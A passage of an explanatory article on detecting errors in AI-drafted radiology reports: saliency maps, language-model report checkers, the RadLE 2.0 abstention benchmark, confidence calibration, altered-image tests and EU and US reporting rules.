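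An independent search also depends on skills that may decline if radiologists rarely practice them. The Decoder cites a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies, in which their detection rate for precancerous lesions without the tool fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Other changes over the same period could explain the drop, but hospitals that rely on radiologists to catch omissions have reason to measure how well those radiologists read without AI.

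A model can make the second pass instead. The reviewing model in Shin's experiment found every omitted emergency, but only because its input described them in words. When the input is an image, a second pass can recover only what the model can detect. Lowering the threshold for reporting also adds false findings, as it did with Wang and Li's voting rules.

### False findings and pointing to the evidence

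To check a statement that a finding is present, the radiologist can try to mark the place in the image that supports it. This is the same test that separates over-calls from fabricated findings. An over-call passes the test because the marked feature is real, so the radiologist also has to consider what else the feature could be.

If the model marks the place, the mark may not show what its answer depended on. A vision-language model that gives the coordinates of a box generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, and can place a plausible box around nothing. Image classifiers, which output a probability for each finding and write no text, often come with saliency maps, heat maps of the areas that most influenced the output. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) examines whether such maps can reveal errors on films from Stanford and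 Hanoi when the classifiers learned from another hospital's films. Its main measure is called enrichment:

enrichment = share of the map's weight inside a region / share of the image that the region covers

If 60 percent of the map's weight falls on a chest region that fills 40 percent of the film, enrichment is 1.5. An evenly spread map scores 1. A low value means the answer may rest on something outside the chest, such as a printed marker. A high value is weaker evidence, because weight on the chest as a whole does not confirm a nodule in one part of it.

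Covering the marked area and running the model again, as Lotfinia and colleagues did, tests more directly whether the answer depends on that area. There is little evidence yet on how many fabricated findings either method would catch in routine work.

Pointing does not help with denials, because the evidence for "no pneumothorax" is the whole outline of both lungs. Catching a false denial requires the same search as catching any other omission. A program can catch some inventions without analyzing the image. It can search drafts for words such as "unchanged" and check whether the model received an earlier film. It can also flag a size in millimeters if the image file had no scale.

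### Automated checks of finished reports

Several groups have tested whether language models can find errors in finished reports. The results range from poor to nearly perfect, depending on the errors and the model.

The poor result comes from Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*. They took 256 reports and made four versions of each, with one inserted error per version. The models received only the text and had to decide whether it contained an error. Adding up the results for CT, MRI and X-ray reports gives these detection rates:

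| Inserted error | Example | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | A lesion moves from the right frontal lobe to the left | 68% | 52% |
| Physical impossibility | Calcifications in the brain become "metal calcifications" | 41% | 31% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | A stable cancer becomes a progressive one | 79% | 67% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent CT scan after a normal chest film | 78% | 66% |
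| **All** | | **66.5%** | **54.0%** |

Both models did worst on impossible findings, which a radiologist would notice at once. The detection rates may overstate the models' ability, because all 1,024 reports contained an error. A program that flagged every report would have scored 100 percent, and the study gives no false alarm rate. But the models had no examples or tuned prompt, so these are baseline results for two older models.

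The best result comes from *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Two senior radiologists found errors in 4.6 percent of the study's 95,582 real reports from a hospital in Kunming. Alibaba's Qwen3 flagged 99 percent of the faulty reports, and 90 percent of its flags were correct. On 300 faulty reports, it found and correctly classified 96 percent of the errors, compared with 45 to 67 percent for three radiologists. It took about 6 seconds per report, while the radiologists took about a minute.

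Many of the errors in Kunming were slips such as a misspelled word, a wrong unit or a misnumbered conclusion, and Qwen3 found nearly all of these. It did less well on contradictions between the description and the conclusion, where only 75 percent of its flags were correct. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues inserted errors meant to be clinically serious, and few of them were slips like those in Kunming.

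A small specialized model may be enough to detect contradictions within a report. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) altered the conclusions of real reports so that they no longer matched the findings. A model with 15 million parameters, trained on one hospital's reports, caught 94.7 percent of the mismatches and falsely flagged 5.8 percent of the unaltered reports. Llama 3.3, the best of the general models that relied on a prompt alone, caught 84.6 percent and falsely flagged 14.2 percent.

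The difference in false alarms matters because most reports are correct. If 46 of 1,000 reports contained such an error, as the rate in Kunming would suggest, the small model would catch about 44 of them and raise 55 false alarms, while Llama would catch 39 and raise 135.

None of these checkers can detect an omission that leaves no trace in the text. Suppose one patient has a small effusion and a lung nodule, and another has only the effusion. Both reports read "Small left effusion. No other abnormality." The first report is wrong, but a checker that receives only the text must give both the same verdict. It can catch an omission only if something else in the text reveals it, such as a nodule that appears in the description but not in the conclusion, or a request to follow up a known nodule that the report never mentions. Wang and colleagues define omissions this way, and their categories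 exclude findings that are missing from the whole report.

Findings that appear on a film but not clearly in its report can be common. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels based on chest films with labels based on the matching reports. Of 165 films that showed collapsed lung tissue according to the image labels, 123 had reports that did not count as positive for it. Some of those reports may have described it in uncertain terms, and some radiologists may have thought it too minor to mention. Still, a program that read only the reports could not have told which of the 123 were mistakes.

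Detecting these omissions requires a checker that processes the image. *RadRef* (2026) scores a report against a model's own assessment of the film. The model estimates the probability of each finding from opposed questions, and contradictory answers move the estimate toward 50 percent. Findings with an uncertain estimate then count for little in the score. If the model puts the probability of a relevant finding at 90 percent and the finding did not come up in the model's own descriptions of the film, its weight is

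|2 × 0.9 − 1| × √|0.9 − 0.5| = 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ 0.51

At a probability of 55 percent, the weight is 0.02. This low weight keeps guesses from dominating the score, but a faint nodule also contributes almost nothing if the checking model gives it a probability near 50 percent. A checker built on the same image encoder as the drafting model may also miss the same findings, so agreement between the two would be weak evidence that nothing was missed.

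### RadLE 2.0

Another approach is to have the model pass doubtful cases to a human. RadLE 2.0, which Datta's group at Ashoka University released in July 2026, measures how well models do this. It compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Each model gives a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know".

According to The Decoder, a correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong one with high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. The example below assumes that each step of confidence is worth 2.5 points, gained or lost. Three invented models answer ten cases:

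| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, at confidence 4 | 5, at confidence 4 | 0 | 50 − 50 = 0 |
| B | 5, at confidence 4 | 1, at confidence 4 | 4 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| C | 5, at confidence 4 | 5, at confidence 1 | 0 | 50 − 12.5 = 37.5 |

All three diagnose half of the cases correctly, and an ordinary accuracy test would rank them equally.

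The human experts had a confidence-weighted score of 988.7 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower, although its raw accuracy was the highest of any model and close to that of the experts. Several commercial models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open models and models trained for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong. Several models would have scored much higher if they had answered "I don't know" more often.

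Models can earn the same total score in very different ways. A model that gives every answer with full confidence could reach 760 points by getting 138 cases right and 62 wrong, or by getting 76 right and leaving the other 124 to radiologists. A separate "handover" index therefore combines the reliability of a model's answers, the share of cases it handles alone, and its success in passing on uncertain ones. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored highest on that index.

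The scoring may also fail to reward honest estimates. If a model stakes x points on an answer that has a probability p of being correct, its expected score is

x × p − x × (1 − p) = x × (2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50 percent, and grows with x. If gains and losses are equal at every step, as in the example, the best strategy is to claim full confidence when p is above 50 percent and decline when it is below. A model could then do well without distinguishing 60 percent from 95 percent, a difference that matters to a radiologist.

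RadLE 2.0 also doesn't show which types of error the models made. Datta and colleagues had planned more detailed scoring of diagnosis and reasoning for the second version. The group has announced a full paper with an error taxonomy, but the paper had apparently not appeared by early December 2026.

Whether a model should abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) tested four open models on the Spanish residency exam, which deducts only a third of a correct answer's value for each mistake. The models averaged 91 to 99 percent confidence with 62 to 76 percent accuracy, but no rule for abstaining at low confidence improved their scores. The penalty is so small that answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 25 percent.

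Passing a case to a human does not guarantee a correct answer either. The experts in RadLE 2.0 earned about half of the possible points. The Hebrew news report *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026) describes an Israeli study in which professionals were highly confident but diagnosed only about 37 percent of difficult X-rays correctly. Radiologists' wording can also mislead, because they tend to be overconfident when they write "very likely" and underconfident when they write "possibly", according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports*.

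### Confidence scores and selective answering

If a model's confidence matched its accuracy, a radiologist could concentrate on its low-confidence statements. Researchers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence exceeded accuracy by 19 to 34 percentage points in eight open models. Larger models were no better calibrated, and no prompting style helped consistently.

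Recalibration, which converts each confidence level into a more realistic one, is an easy partial remedy. For open-ended questions, it reduced the calibration error of the models' stated confidence from 0.42 to 0.04. But it does not change how the answers rank by confidence. If a model gives 95 percent confidence to a wrong answer and 90 percent to a correct one, recalibration might lower these to 65 and 60 percent, and a radiologist who checks the lowest-confidence answers first would still start with the correct one.

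Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, instead trained a model to state its confidence in its own reports. Their method, ConRad, rewards the model with a logarithmic score, which avoids the weakness of a simple points scale. If a statement has a 60 percent chance of being correct, the expected reward at a stated confidence c is

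0.6 × ln(c) + 0.4 × ln(1 − c)

This comes to −0.67 at c = 0.6 and −0.98 at c = 0.9. No other value of c does better than 0.6, so the best strategy is to give the true probability.

ConRad reduced the calibration error for whole reports from 0.64 to 0.11, and for single sentences from 0.44 to 0.24. How many errors this would help a radiologist catch is a separate question. The reference reports supported only 42 percent of the model's 6,317 sentences, so about 3,660 were unsupported. From the published precision at each confidence level, one can estimate how many of these a radiologist would find by checking only the less confident sentences:

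| Sentences the radiologist checks | Share of all sentences | Share of unsupported sentences among them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence below 6 out of 10 | 27% | 33% |
| Confidence below 8 out of 10 | 67% | 75% |

Checking the same number of sentences at random would catch 27 and 67 percent. The scores are so much better calibrated than before, but still of little use for choosing which sentences to check. Three clinical raters also assessed 50 reports, and ConRad's confidence separated the fully acceptable ones from the others with an area under the ROC curve of 0.61, not much better than chance.

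Sentence-level confidence scores also cannot flag omitted findings, even with better training, because an omitted finding has no sentence to score. A score for the whole report could reflect omissions, but it would not show where to look.

A system that gives a probability for every finding does not have this problem. Yesil (2026), in *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors*, describes a classifier that abstains on one finding at a time. It calculates the entropy of each prediction:

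H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 when p is 50 percent and 0.29 when p is 5 or 95 percent. If the entropy is above a set limit, the radiologist decides. This method can catch omissions because it would send a 40 percent probability of an effusion to the radiologist, even though the classifier alone would answer "no".

When the classifier abstained on 30 percent of its predictions, its balanced error (the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate) fell by 25 to 36 percent on the rest. If ordinary errors fell by the same proportion, the 30 percent that went to radiologists contained about half of all the errors. Radiologists would then find more errors in the same amount of time than they would using ConRad's sentence scores, but the classifier covered only four findings and did not generate reports. Vision-language models that classify each finding before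 generating a report, like the chest CT system described earlier, might be able to use the same method.

Hospitals may want a guarantee that the answers they accept without review are reliable. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) calculated how many answers five open models could give under such a guarantee. They looked for a confidence threshold above which they could be 95 percent certain that the error rate on similar questions would stay below a limit.

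With an error limit of 20 percent and one threshold for all five models, the best ready-made confidence measure allowed 11.5 percent of answers on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. Using 1,000 labeled questions to retrain a measure and set its threshold raised this to 37.6 percent. For each of the three most accurate models, about half of the answers could be allowed if the model had its own threshold, without retraining. With an error limit of 5 percent, no method could provide a guarantee for any model. Radiologists' everyday error rate is 3 to 5 percent, so a guarantee of 20 percent is far from what a hospital would need.

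### Ungrounded answers and changed images

Confidence scores are a poor way to find ungrounded answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues replaced the medical images in one of their test sets with unrelated everyday pictures and looked at the answers that stayed the same. None of the confidence measures they had trained on the models' internal states was lower for these answers. Confidence was lower when they simply asked the model in a follow-up question whether its answer was correct.

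Changing the image and running the model again is more dependable. Before buying a system, a hospital could take 50 of its own films on which the model correctly reports a finding and replace each with a film that lacks the finding. If the model still reported the finding on 25 of the replacements, the true rate would probably lie between 37 and 63 percent. That range is narrow enough to rule out a model whose reports don't depend on the film, but not to choose between two good models. The hospital would have to repeat the test for each important finding and after every update.

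Altered images can also help flag errors during use. Byun and colleagues compared each model's outputs before and after altering the image to compute a hallucination score, then combined that score with the model's confidence. Unlike recalibration, this changed the ranking of the answers. The area under the ROC curve for separating right answers from wrong ones rose by 5 percentage points on average and by 7 on open-ended questions. For Qwen3-VL-8B on open-ended questions, it rose from 0.64 to 0.75 with one measure of confidence. Many wrong answers would still rank above correct ones, and each answer requires extra runs, so a hospital might limit this check to findings where a mistake would be dangerous.

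### Rules on human review and error logging

The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is, or is part of, a medical device that needs outside assessment. The Act requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them, and it specifically mentions the danger of automation bias. The systems must record events automatically, hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and developers must report serious incidents. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, and to December 2, 2027 for other high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

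In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration about deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries. The agency's problem codes include "false negative result" and "false positive result", which is the closest any of these rules come to requiring reports by error type. The codes do not separate over-calls from fabricated findings, and none covers a correct but ungrounded answer.

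In a 2024 joint statement, radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand also advised departments to keep checking AI tools after installing them.

Incident-reporting rules miss most of the useful evidence, because an error that the radiologist corrects before signing harms nobody and need not be reported. A department could collect this evidence by saving the model's draft alongside each final report. A finding that the radiologist added suggests an omission, one that she deleted suggests an over-call or a fabrication, and a changed side suggests a mislocation. Some edits only change the style. Comparing the two versions also cannot reveal errors that the radiologist missed, so the department would still need independent readings of a random sample.
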